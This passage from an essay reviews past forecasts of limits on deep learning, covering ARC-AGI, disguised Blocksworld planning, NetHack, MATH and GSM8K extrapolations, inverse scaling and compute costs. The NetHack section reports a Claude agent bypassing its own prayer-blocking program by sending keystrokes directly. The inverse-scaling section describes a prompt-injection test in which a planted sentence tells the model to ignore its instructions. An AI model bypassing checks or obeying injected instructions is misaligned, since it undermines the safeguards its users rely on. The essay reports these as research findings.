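| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3, 2020: 0%; GPT-4o, 2024: 5% | o3, December 2024: 75.7% or 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Best contest entry, 2025: 24% | Best contest entry, 2026: 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Best model at launch: 0.51%; in July: 7.78% | GPT-6 Astra, September: 62.7% or 99.9% |

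ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with more complicated rules. ARC Prize reported that the winner of the 2025 contest spent only 20 cents per puzzle. In December 2026, four teams passed the 85% score needed for the Grand Prize, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Their programs had to run offline, so they could not use the largest commercial models.

#### The interactive version

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the actions do and what the goal is. Scoring depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a person who is also playing for the first time. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a completed level as

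(human actions / AI actions)².

If a person takes 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model gets 1% for the level. A model would score 25% if it finished every level but took twice as many actions as a person. The very low scores of early 2026 therefore don't mean that models completed almost no levels.

The scores also depend heavily on the harness around the model. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* showed that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it kept its earlier reasoning and could summarize long histories. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened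 so far, and use it to plan. This harness scored about 99% on the public games without any change to the models, though the procedure reran low-scoring games on a stronger model and kept the better result.

By September such elaborate help was no longer necessary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning, at a cost of about $19,000. The model wrote down each game's rules in its own symbolic shorthand. According to Faisal, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without it in December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then led the standard ranking with 81.2%.

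Chollet was right about how progress would come. Pretraining larger models barely raised scores on the first version of ARC, and the later gains came with methods closer to the program search he had recommended. But the systems that solved it are deep networks, so anyone who took ARC to show that deep learning could never solve such tasks was wrong.

It is harder to say whether models have the ability Chollet had in mind. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it learns a new game efficiently once it starts playing. But Chollet's definition also counts the experience a learner brings, and the score leaves out the enormous amount of text and practice in a model's training. ARC Prize is planning a fourth version of its benchmark for early 2027, which will test whether models can invent new ideas.

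### Blocks, and blocks in disguise

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University began testing whether language models can plan. Most of their test problems come from Blocksworld, a standard exercise in AI. Suppose a red block stands on a blue one, a yellow block is on the table, and the goal is to have the blue block on the yellow one. A hand can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. One valid plan is to take the red block off, put it down, pick up the blue block and stack it on the yellow one. A program checks every step, so any valid plan counts.

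Early GPT-3 models solved at most 5% of such problems, and GPT-4 solved about a third. Kambhampati still argued in 2023 that the models were retrieving pieces of similar plans from their training data rather than planning, and that they needed an outside program to check their plans.

His group's disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, is a good test of this. It keeps the logic of every problem but replaces the words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", for example, and stacking it becomes "overcome". The new words don't affect a classical planner, a program that searches systematically through possible moves. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), one such planner solved all 600 disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each. Language models up to 2024 solved a few percent at best, even those that did much better on the plain version, as Kambhampati's explanation predicts.

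Then OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. It got 97.8% on plain Blocksworld and 52.8% on the version disguised with misleading words, according to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). On a version with random strings in place of the misleading words, it got 37.3%. It solved only about a quarter of a set of larger problems. So o1-preview could plan to some extent without familiar words, but they still helped it a great deal, and it usually failed when a problem needed a long plan.

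Later models lost most of these weaknesses. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on eight kinds of planning problem, some of which needed plans of more than 200 steps. Its chain of thought showed that it often recognized disguised problems, such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, from their structure alone, even though every name had changed. Kambhampati's explanation could still be right for those problems, since a model that recognizes a problem may remember how to solve it. But on the four kinds it did not recognize, it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer problems when they were disguised. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, solved 20 of the ordinary problems and none of the disguised ones.

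The contrast between those two models suggests that reasoning training mattered more than size, although Gemini 3.1 Pro is also newer and differs in other ways. Kambhampati's group was therefore right that language models like GPT-4 could not plan reliably and that making them larger did little to help them solve the disguised problems, but wrong that a model would need an outside program to check its plans.

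An outside planner still helps some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes a system in which language models translate a problem into a formal planning language so that a classical planner can solve it. With GPT-5.4, the system scored perfectly on three of four problem sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, while the model alone did much worse. With Gemini-3-flash, the system made almost no difference because the model already averaged about 97% alone. A classical planner is also far cheaper to run than a language model, and its plans are guaranteed to be valid if the problem is described correctly.

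### NetHack

In NetHack, a computer game from 1987, the player explores about 50 levels of a dungeon, retrieves an amulet and "ascends" to win. The dungeon is different in every game, and a player whose character dies has to start over. A win can take hundreds of thousands of moves.

In the 2021 NetHack Challenge, symbolic programs competed against neural networks, with a separate prize for each. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that symbolic programs took the top three places, though no program came close to winning the game. The winner of the challenge, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category. Even that entry was a hybrid that used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for almost everything else.

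AutoAscend's programmers had coded in what good players know. A hungry character, for example, first eats safe corpses from the ground, then its stored food, and prays as a last resort, but never within 500 turns of its previous prayer. A network that learns by trial and error has to discover such a rule from rare, delayed rewards. Hambro and colleagues added that nobody knew how best to give a network the advice in NetHack's online guides. They made no forecast, writing only that symbolic programs "currently" did better.

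*NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) put the lead of AutoAscend, a symbolic program, at more than a factor of four. The lead was probably that large because the paper compared AutoAscend with entries that were neural throughout. Networks trained to imitate AutoAscend improved on earlier neural players, but the paper concluded that "mere scaling is insufficient" to catch up with the best symbolic programs. Two months later, Jens Tuyls and colleagues found that the scores of networks trained by imitation rose smoothly with training compute. The two results are compatible, since scores can rise steadily and still be far below those of the best symbolic programs.

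Today's agents are language models that have read the online guides, which solves the problem of supplying advice, and they can write their own tools. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) followed Claude Opus 5.5 as it gained experience with the game. At the first checkpoint, the model went down to the eleventh dungeon level with a beginner's character, prayed at the wrong moment and died with 576 points. It had a program that would have blocked the prayer, but it bypassed the program by sending keystrokes directly. It then added a rule to pray only through the program. By the tenth checkpoint it was following the rule, and it scored 25,822 points.

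That score is almost five times AutoAscend's median, but it comes from one game, and AutoAscend's scores also varied widely. AutoAscend scored more than 30,000 in one game out of 20 when it played as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. Later versions of the Claude agent also sometimes bypassed the program again and died while praying. Points are a poor measure in any case, because some experts win with as few as possible. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) therefore also reports the estimated chance that a person who reached the same dungeon level and experience level as the player would go on to win.

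These results can't show whether scaling can close the gap, because a fair comparison would need hundreds of games with the same mix of characters. But the way the Claude agent improved gives some support to the symbolic side, because between the two games it wrote down an explicit rule about when to pray, much as AutoAscend's programmers had done by hand.

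## Trends measured across model sizes

Researchers who test several sizes of a model on the same benchmark can plot accuracy against size and extend the line to estimate how large a model would have to be to pass. Some of the most pessimistic estimates of the period came from such extrapolations. Most of the people who made them were not opponents of neural networks, and several trained large models professionally.

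### The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. In one of the easier problems, the solver must count the different pairs of marbles that can be chosen from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The answer is seven. A model gets credit only if its final answer is exactly right. A few people also tried 20 problems each. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

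The models did far worse. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four sizes of GPT-2 on a large collection of practice problems and then on MATH's training problems.

| GPT-2 parameters | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

They estimated that, if accuracy kept rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The first and last rows of the table are enough to rebuild this figure. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters is a fifteenfold increase, or 1.18 tenfold increases, and it brought 1.5 percentage points:

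1.5 / 1.18 ≈ 1.3 points per tenfold increase

(40 − 6.9) / 1.3 ≈ 26 tenfold increases

1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵ parameters.

GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10¹¹.

The exponent is much less certain than it looks. The test set has 5,000 problems, so chance alone can easily move a score of 6% by a third of a point. By the same arithmetic, a true gain of 2.0 points across the four models would give about 10²⁹ parameters, and a gain of 1.0 would give about 10⁴⁸. But all of these numbers are enormous, and Hendrycks and colleagues used theirs only to argue that relying on size alone was impractical. They wrote that large improvements would need "new algorithmic advancements from the broader research community".

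### What broke the line

In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a 540-billion-parameter model that scored 50.3% on the MATH benchmark, far more than professional forecasters had expected by then. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) started from PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, and made one change after another, so the source of the gain can be traced.

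| Parameters | PaLM | After training on mathematical text | With majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The mathematical text came to 38.5 billion tokens, about half from scientific papers and half from web pages with formulas. Ordinary processing of web pages often destroys formulas, so Lewkowycz and colleagues took care to keep them intact. In majority voting, the model writes many solutions to the same problem (64 for the largest model, 256 for the others) and submits the most common final answer. This works because there are usually many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so wrong answers split the vote.

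The first column comes closest to a test of size alone. PaLM gained about 4 points per tenfold increase in parameters, three times the rate of GPT-2, but at that rate it would still have needed roughly 10¹⁹ parameters to reach 40%. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva passed 40% with voting, although it was about a third of the size of GPT-3, which scored 5.2% in 2021.

A third change, not shown in the table, was that the prompt contained four problems with worked solutions, so the model wrote out its own steps before answering. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that written steps lowered accuracy. The largest GPT-2 fell from 6.9% to 5.3% when it had to produce a full solution first, probably because an early mistake made the rest of the solution go wrong. The researchers correctly expected this to change once models wrote more reliably.

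Model size still mattered a great deal. Extra training on mathematical text raised the smallest model's score by about 13 points and the largest model's by 25, even though the largest was trained on only 26 billion tokens in this stage, compared with 164 billion for the smallest. Proponents of scaling can fairly argue that the new methods worked as well as they did because the models were large.

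Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether Minerva had memorized the answers. They took 100 problems that the middle-sized model had answered correctly with high confidence, searched for them in the mathematical web pages, and found none. When they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems, the model did about as well as before. But they found that about 8% of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning.

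Hendrycks and colleagues correctly predicted that progress on MATH would come from new methods rather than size alone. Mathematical text is data rather than an algorithm, but they had also made the case for data by showing that their practice problems raised a small GPT-2 to the level of a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that had not seen them. The 10³⁵ figure was badly wrong if read as a forecast that MATH would remain unsolved for decades, since later reasoning models solve nearly all of it.

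### Grade-school word problems

OpenAI published a similar estimate for much easier problems in October 2021. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Cobbe and colleagues trained several sizes of GPT-3 on the problems and made what they called a naive extrapolation from the results. They estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems.

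"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" cited this number as a reason to look for a better method, and proposed adding a verifier, a second network that learns to judge whether a solution is correct. The first network writes 100 solutions to a problem, and the one the verifier scores highest becomes the answer. Adding a verifier improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its work and 5.2% when it had to answer directly, so the finding about GPT-2 on MATH did not carry over to this larger model and easier problems.

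*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, December 2023) reported a score of 81.5% using a generator and a verifier with 1.3 billion parameters each. The 2021 estimate was nearly four million times their combined size. The generator alone scored 68.2%, and a version of it with 125 million parameters, close to the size of the smallest GPT-2, scored 63.1%.

However, Liu and colleagues needed a large model to create the small model's training data. For about $3,600, they had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million practice problems modeled on GSM8K's training questions, each with a solution in the form of a short Python program. The small model learned to write such programs, and a computer ran them to do the arithmetic. TinyGSM therefore shows that a small model can solve grade-school math problems when trained on data from a large one. It provides little evidence about other kinds of problems, which the small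 model wasn't trained on.

Cobbe and colleagues were right about the route as well, and in their case the route included the method they had proposed themselves.

### Why a flat score can hide progress

Both benchmarks score only the final answer, and a solution with one wrong step usually ends in a wrong answer. By the formula LeCun used for long answers, if a model gets each of n steps right independently with probability p, it solves the problem with probability pⁿ.

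| Accuracy on each step | Ten-step problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per step raises its benchmark score only from about 0% to 11%. Improving from 80% to 95% per step then raises the score to 60%. Someone who tracked only the score would see a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

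The same calculation shows how much the MATH estimate depended on the choice of scale. Suppose, unrealistically, that every MATH problem took exactly ten steps. GPT-2's rise from 5.4% to 6.9% would then correspond to a rise in step accuracy from 74.7% to 76.5%, and solving 40% of the problems would require 91.2%. If step accuracy rather than the score had kept growing in a straight line, reaching that level would have taken about nine tenfold increases in size instead of 26, or around 3 × 10¹⁸ parameters instead of 10³⁵. That is still impractically large, so the conclusion about size holds, but the specific estimate is unreliable because it changes by a factor of 10¹⁶ with the choice of scale.

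In June 2022 a group led by Jason Wei at Google collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. The next year Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford asked whether such abilities were "a mirage". GPT-3's arithmetic scores, for example, jumped as the models grew when only a perfect answer counted, but rose smoothly when a nearly correct answer earned partial credit.

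I think these positions are closer than they sound, but they differ on whether anyone could have predicted the jump. Schaeffer's group showed that a smooth measure often exists. A forecaster, though, has to find it in advance and know how it translates into the score people care about, usually whether the answer is right. In 2024 Schaeffer and others found a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests, where the score also depends on how much probability a model gives to the particular wrong options.

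*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) tested DeepMind's Gopher family on a high school reading exam with four options per question. Models with 0.4, 1.4 and 7.1 billion parameters scored 27.2%, 26.0% and 30.6%, barely better than guessing. Extending that trend by the method used for the MATH estimate would have predicted about 35% for the full Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, but it scored 71.6%. The rise may have been gradual, since the family had no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters. Still, a skeptic who had seen only the three smaller models would have had no warning of it, so scores near chance are weak evidence of a plateau.

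### Gopher's weak gains in mathematics and logic

Rae and colleagues were more interested in where size had failed to help. They compared Gopher with the best of its smaller relatives on 152 tasks, all trained on the same text for the same number of tokens. Gopher improved by more than a quarter on 79 tasks and by less on 57. On the remaining 16 it did no better or did worse. The largest gains came in medicine, science, the humanities and other subjects that reward knowing things, and the smallest in mathematics, logic and common sense. (In common sense the smaller models were already fairly good, which left less to gain.)

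"Scaling Language Models: Methods, Analysis & Insights from Training Gopher" (2021) concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. On MMLU's abstract algebra questions, accuracy went from 28% with a 7.1-billion-parameter model to 25% with the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. On high school mathematics, it went from 23.0% to 23.7%. Each question has four options, so all of these scores are about what guessing would produce, and the apparent decline in algebra is only three questions out of 100. The scores are good evidence that Gopher could not do the mathematics, but they are weak evidence that a larger model would do no better.

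Rae and colleagues had limited their claim to certain kinds of reasoning and to scale alone, and later results mostly support it in that form. PaLM's score on MMLU's science and mathematics questions as a group rose from 22.0% with 8 billion parameters to 58.7% with 540 billion. But size helped little on the competition problems in MATH, where the breakthrough came with training on mathematical text, writing out the steps and voting among answers.

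In fact-checking, larger models got better at telling true claims from false ones when they had to rely on memory, but no better at telling false claims from claims that lacked enough evidence. Rae and colleagues suspected that the larger models knew more facts but did not understand misinformation more deeply.

### Questions that invite a false answer

Larger models improved slowly or not at all on the tasks described above. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) expected larger models to do worse on their test, *TruthfulQA*, because language models learn to predict what people write, and people write many false things. A model that predicts this text better should be more likely to repeat common misconceptions.

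On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and superstition, the largest models in several families were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. With a prompt that encouraged care, the largest GPT-3 achieved the best result, answering 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

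Two features of the test exaggerate the trend. Lin and colleagues wrote 437 of the questions by trying drafts on the largest GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly, which made the test harder for that model. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which favors small models that give uninformative answers. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

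TruthfulQA included three checks that addressed objections to its finding that larger models were less truthful. The same decline appeared in another family of models, which had played no part in choosing the questions, and in a multiple-choice version where a model couldn't score by being vague. The most convincing check changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on those questions, which suggests that the decline came from the misconceptions the original questions targeted and not from the style of the questions.

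Lin and colleagues doubted that a GPT-3 five times larger would do dramatically better on TruthfulQA, and recommended training on some goal other than imitating web text. Gopher's results, published a few months later, showed truthfulness improving with size within that family, and the largest model was the first to do significantly better than guessing on the multiple-choice version. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA and that post-training with human ratings brought a large improvement. Such post-training is very nearly what Lin and colleagues had recommended, so they were right about how to improve truthfulness, but its decline with model size was less general than their first results suggested.

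### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling occurs when performance on a task gets worse as models grow. In 2022 a group based largely at New York University offered prizes of up to $100,000 for examples. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest drew 99 entries. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000, and none won a higher prize, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world.

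The winning tasks are easy for people. In one, the model must end a quotation beginning "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Small models do this more often than large ones, which have memorized the saying more thoroughly and tend to choose "fonder". In another, the model must give the first digit of π after π is redefined as 462. In a third, it must say what a beagle is not a type of, choosing between "dog" and "pigeon".

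The beagle question shows how a decline can reverse. A small model can't process the format, so it answers at random and is right about half the time. A larger model answers as if the "not" were absent and picks "dog" with high confidence. It has learned an easier task that resembles the real one, so its score falls below 50%. A model that also handled the "not" would be right nearly always, so accuracy would rise again.

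In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this with PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on those four. Having the model write out its reasoning helped on most tasks, and on one that tests a simple rule of logic it raised accuracy to nearly 100% at every model size.

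McKenzie and colleagues accepted the reversals but thought "U-shaped" was too favorable a description of some of them. On three of the six tasks, including the quotation task, the largest PaLM model still did worse than smaller versions. They also had GPT-4 results for a few tasks.

| Task | Largest PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a bet by its odds, not by how it turned out | Strong recovery | 100% |
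| Apply "if P then Q; not Q; so not P" | Some recovery, still below the smallest model | Nearly perfect |
| Solve an equation after examples with repetitive answers | Improved with size throughout | Nearly perfect |
| Choose the new fact that would explain an event | Kept getting worse | Good |
| Break a repeating pattern when told to | Kept getting worse | Mixed |
| End a famous phrase with a different word | Slight recovery, below chance | Below chance, and below every GPT-3 model |

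GPT-4 differed from its predecessors in more than size, so PaLM is the better test of scaling alone. Most of the tasks also measured only which of two given answers a model assigned a higher probability, so the model could not reason before answering. This was a reasonable way to study pretraining, but it is not how people use models now.

McKenzie and colleagues claimed only that scale alone may not lead to progress on some tasks. That has held for some of their eleven tasks, up to the largest models tested. The stronger reading, that performance on these tasks would keep falling as models grew, proved wrong for most of them within a year.

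### Inverse scaling in 2025 and 2026

In the tasks that resisted improvement longest, the right answer contradicts something the model has seen many times. Leading reasoning models still had this weakness in 2025, when they gave the standard solutions to familiar puzzles that Kai Yan's group had altered. This is a harder form of the "Absence makes the heart grow" problem, but Yan's experiment did not compare model sizes, so it can't show whether the problem gets worse with scale.

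*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) compares models of different sizes in four openly available families. It identifies 115 benchmark problems, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark, on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. On problems of this kind, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters got 48% to 68% right, and those with 70 to 405 billion got 41% to 54%. According to its title, requiring short answers reversed the order, which would suggest that the larger models did worse because their answers were long-winded, not because they lacked ability. In any large set of problems, larger models will do worse on some by luck, and selecting the problems that show a decline makes it look bigger than it is. Larger models still did as well or better on the great majority of problems.

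*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks built so that models become less accurate as they reason for longer. This differs from the effect the Inverse Scaling Prize tested, because the model stays the same size and only the length of its reasoning changes.

McKenzie and colleagues made one forecast, which was that larger models would probably keep getting worse at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in text that a model is supposed to process. In their contest task, the model had to capitalize a series of sentences, one of which told it to ignore its instructions and list the Seven Dwarfs. Models at first improved with scale as they learned to follow the examples. Beyond about 10²¹ operations of training compute, they got worse because they had become better at following instructions, including the planted one. Prompt injection is still a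 serious security problem for AI agents in 2026. It is harder to say whether larger models are more vulnerable than smaller ones, because developers now train models specifically to resist it. Testing the forecast would require comparing models of different sizes without that training.

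## Forecasts that computing power, money or text would run out

Some forecasters didn't dispute that larger networks would keep improving, but expected developers to run short of the computing power, money or text needed to train them. A benchmark score alone can't refute such a forecast, which has to be compared with what developers later spent and what they got for the money.

### Why halving the error might take sixteen times the computing

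The most detailed case came in July 2020, when Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that neural networks need a lot of computing power by design, because they are built with almost no assumptions about what matters in the data.

A simulation in the paper shows how much more data and computation that flexibility requires. In it, a quantity depends on 10 of 1,000 possible variables. A model built with only those 10 needs 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while one built with all 1,000 needs 1,500. Penalizing the second model for every variable it uses reduces this to 175 observations, but saves much less computation. Thompson and colleagues compared neural networks to this penalized model.

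From there they derived a lower bound. The image networks of the time had more parameters than training examples (one had 480 million parameters for ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures), and Thompson and colleagues argued that the parameters must grow in proportion to the number of examples, n. The cost of training is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows as n². Statistical theory adds that the typical error of an estimate shrinks at best as 1/√n, which means that cutting the error by a factor of k takes k² times as many examples. Together,

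compute ∝ n² and n ∝ k², so compute ∝ k⁴.

Halving the error therefore takes at least four times the data, four times the parameters and 16 times the computation. The 1/√n rule applies to errors in estimating a quantity, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that the share of pictures a model mislabels is not always equivalent to that kind of error.

They then collected 1,058 papers to see how steep the relation was in practice, covering five tasks: classifying images, detecting objects in them, answering questions about a text, finding names in a text, and translation. For image classification on ImageNet, the exponent was about 9 (95% interval 7 to 13.9) when they counted the operations a network performs on one picture. It was about 14 when they used "hardware burden", the number of processors times their speed times the training time. The exponent was 7.7 for question answering and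 around 50 for the other three tasks.

The exponents near 50 rest on little data, because most papers did not report enough about their hardware. Only 33 models had usable figures for object detection, and only 13 each for recognizing names in text and for English-to-French translation. Steep exponents were also not unusual. Under the 2020 scaling law for language models, halving the loss takes about 9,000 times the parameters, which is an exponent of about 13. Developers scaled up language models anyway.

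### The hundred-billion-dollar ImageNet score

In 2020 the best network got 11.5% of ImageNet's pictures wrong on its first guess. (Error rates in the yearly contest were lower because it allowed five guesses.) Reducing the first-guess error rate to 5% would be a 2.3-fold improvement, and the computing power needed for that depends on the exponent.

| Exponent | Computation needed for a 2.3-fold improvement |
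|---|---|
| 4 (theoretical minimum) | 28 times as much |
| 7 | 340 times |
| 9 | 1,800 times |
| 14 | 116,000 times |

Thompson and colleagues used the last of these. The 2020 result had taken about 10²³ operations and $1 million. Reaching an error of 5% would take about 10²⁸ operations and $100 billion ($10¹¹), and reaching 1% would cost $10²⁰. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well but put the cost of the 5% target at $10¹⁹, a hundred million times higher. The estimate of 10³⁵ parameters for the MATH benchmark was also this sensitive to the choice of curve.

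Thompson and colleagues gave these dollar figures to show how much more efficient deep learning had to become, and did not expect anyone to pay them. Their forecast applied only to progress "along current lines," which they said was becoming unsustainable, so researchers would have to make deep learning dramatically more efficient or switch to other methods.

### What happened to the targets

| Benchmark | Error in 2020 | First target | Projected cost | Later result |
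|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (images) | 11.5% | 5% | $10¹¹ | 9.0% in 2022 |
| COCO (object detection) | 46.7% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | 34% in 2023 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (questions) | 4.6% | 2% | $10⁷ | About 4.3% by 2022 |

None of these later results reached its target, but on the first two benchmarks the progress cost far less than the fitted curves implied.

CoCa, a Google model, achieved the ImageNet result after training for about five days on 2,048 chips. At list prices of around $3 per chip-hour, that training would cost less than $1 million. With an exponent of 14, cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 9.0% should have taken about 30 times the computation of the 2020 model, but CoCa used two or three times that model's computation by the hardware-burden measure.

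A system called Co-DETR reduced the error on COCO to 34%, about three quarters of the way to the target. With an exponent of 50, this would have required about eight million times as much computation and cost trillions of dollars, but Co-DETR's main network has only about 300 million parameters, fewer than the leading image classifier of 2020.

Faulty labels also make it hard to tell how far models were from the 5% error target on ImageNet. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 6% of the labels are wrong in its validation set, on which researchers usually report results. A model that named every object correctly would therefore miss the target, and could reach it only by reproducing some of the wrong labels. Google researchers later examined a subset for which people had listed every acceptable label. The best models of 2022 got more than 97% of it right, and nearly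 half of their remaining "mistakes" were in fact correct. On this subset models had passed the 5% target, though the 2020 network would also have scored better with the corrected labels.

The SQuAD target of 2% error has a similar problem. A program gets credit for choosing the same words from a passage as the annotators did, and people have an error of about 8.8% by this measure. Models' error was well below that in 2020, but reaching 2% would mean matching the annotators' choice of words far more closely than other people do. The projected cost of $10 million is small by the standards of later training runs, so money was not the obstacle.

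Thompson and colleagues were right that progress would depend on greater efficiency, which improved a great deal and made the improvements in vision possible. Their extrapolations gave poor estimates of cost, especially for object detection. Their claim that computational limits would "soon be constraining" for a range of applications can't be judged without a definition of "constraining". Developers have often been short of chips, but progress did not stall.

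### Pesenti on what anyone could afford

Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, predicted in 2019 that money would limit scaling. In July, VentureBeat (2019) reported his view that more computation still brought gains but that nobody could keep increasing it tenfold every year, as researchers had done since 2012. In December he told Wired that a top experiment might now cost seven figures, but that "it's not going to go to nine or ten figures, nobody can afford that" (Knight, 2019). He said the field was going to hit a wall and in many ways already had.

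He was right about the yearly rate. GPT-3, released the following year, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. Tenfold growth a year from there would have led to training runs of 3 × 10²⁹ operations by 2026, but actual runs have been much smaller.

| Model | Year | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | About 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | About 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ (outside estimate) |
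| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ (outside estimate) |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | Under 10²⁶ |

The last row comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and that some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs had advanced the frontier. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes post-training. A commenter there points out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the very largest may have used more.

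Costs soon passed the ceiling Pesenti had predicted. Less than three and a half years after the Facebook interview, Knight (2023) reported in *OpenAI's CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over* that GPT-4 had cost over $100 million, a nine-figure sum. The claim that the field had in many ways already hit the wall also failed, since GPT-3 appeared within six months of the interview.

It is less clear whether any single training run has cost $1 billion or more. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, and even a run of Grok 4's estimated size would cost about $700 million. These rough figures leave out failed runs, preliminary experiments and salaries.

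But Pesenti's reason was that nobody could afford such sums, and companies plainly can. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. At its current rate, Anthropic would take two and a half years to spend $100 billion, the predicted cost of reaching a 5% error rate on ImageNet. These budgets also cover research experiments and running models for customers, so they can grow much faster than the cost of one training run.

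Pesenti had also argued more generally that costs cannot keep multiplying forever, and the industry could still reach that limit. Lohn and Musser (2022) made a similar argument in *AI and Compute*. They noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the computation of the best-known 2012 model, or about five times more each year, and wrote that such growth could not last long. If the estimate for Grok 4 is right, the computation used in the largest runs kept growing a little over fourfold a year until 2025. Lohn and Musser gave no date for when growth would slow, so their prediction is hard to judge.

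The sources of further growth are now easier to identify. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Leading developers have also been using a growing share of the world's AI chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they probably still used less than half. It warned that once this share stops rising, their growth will depend on how fast the world can produce chips. By that month, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion.

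### Running out of good text

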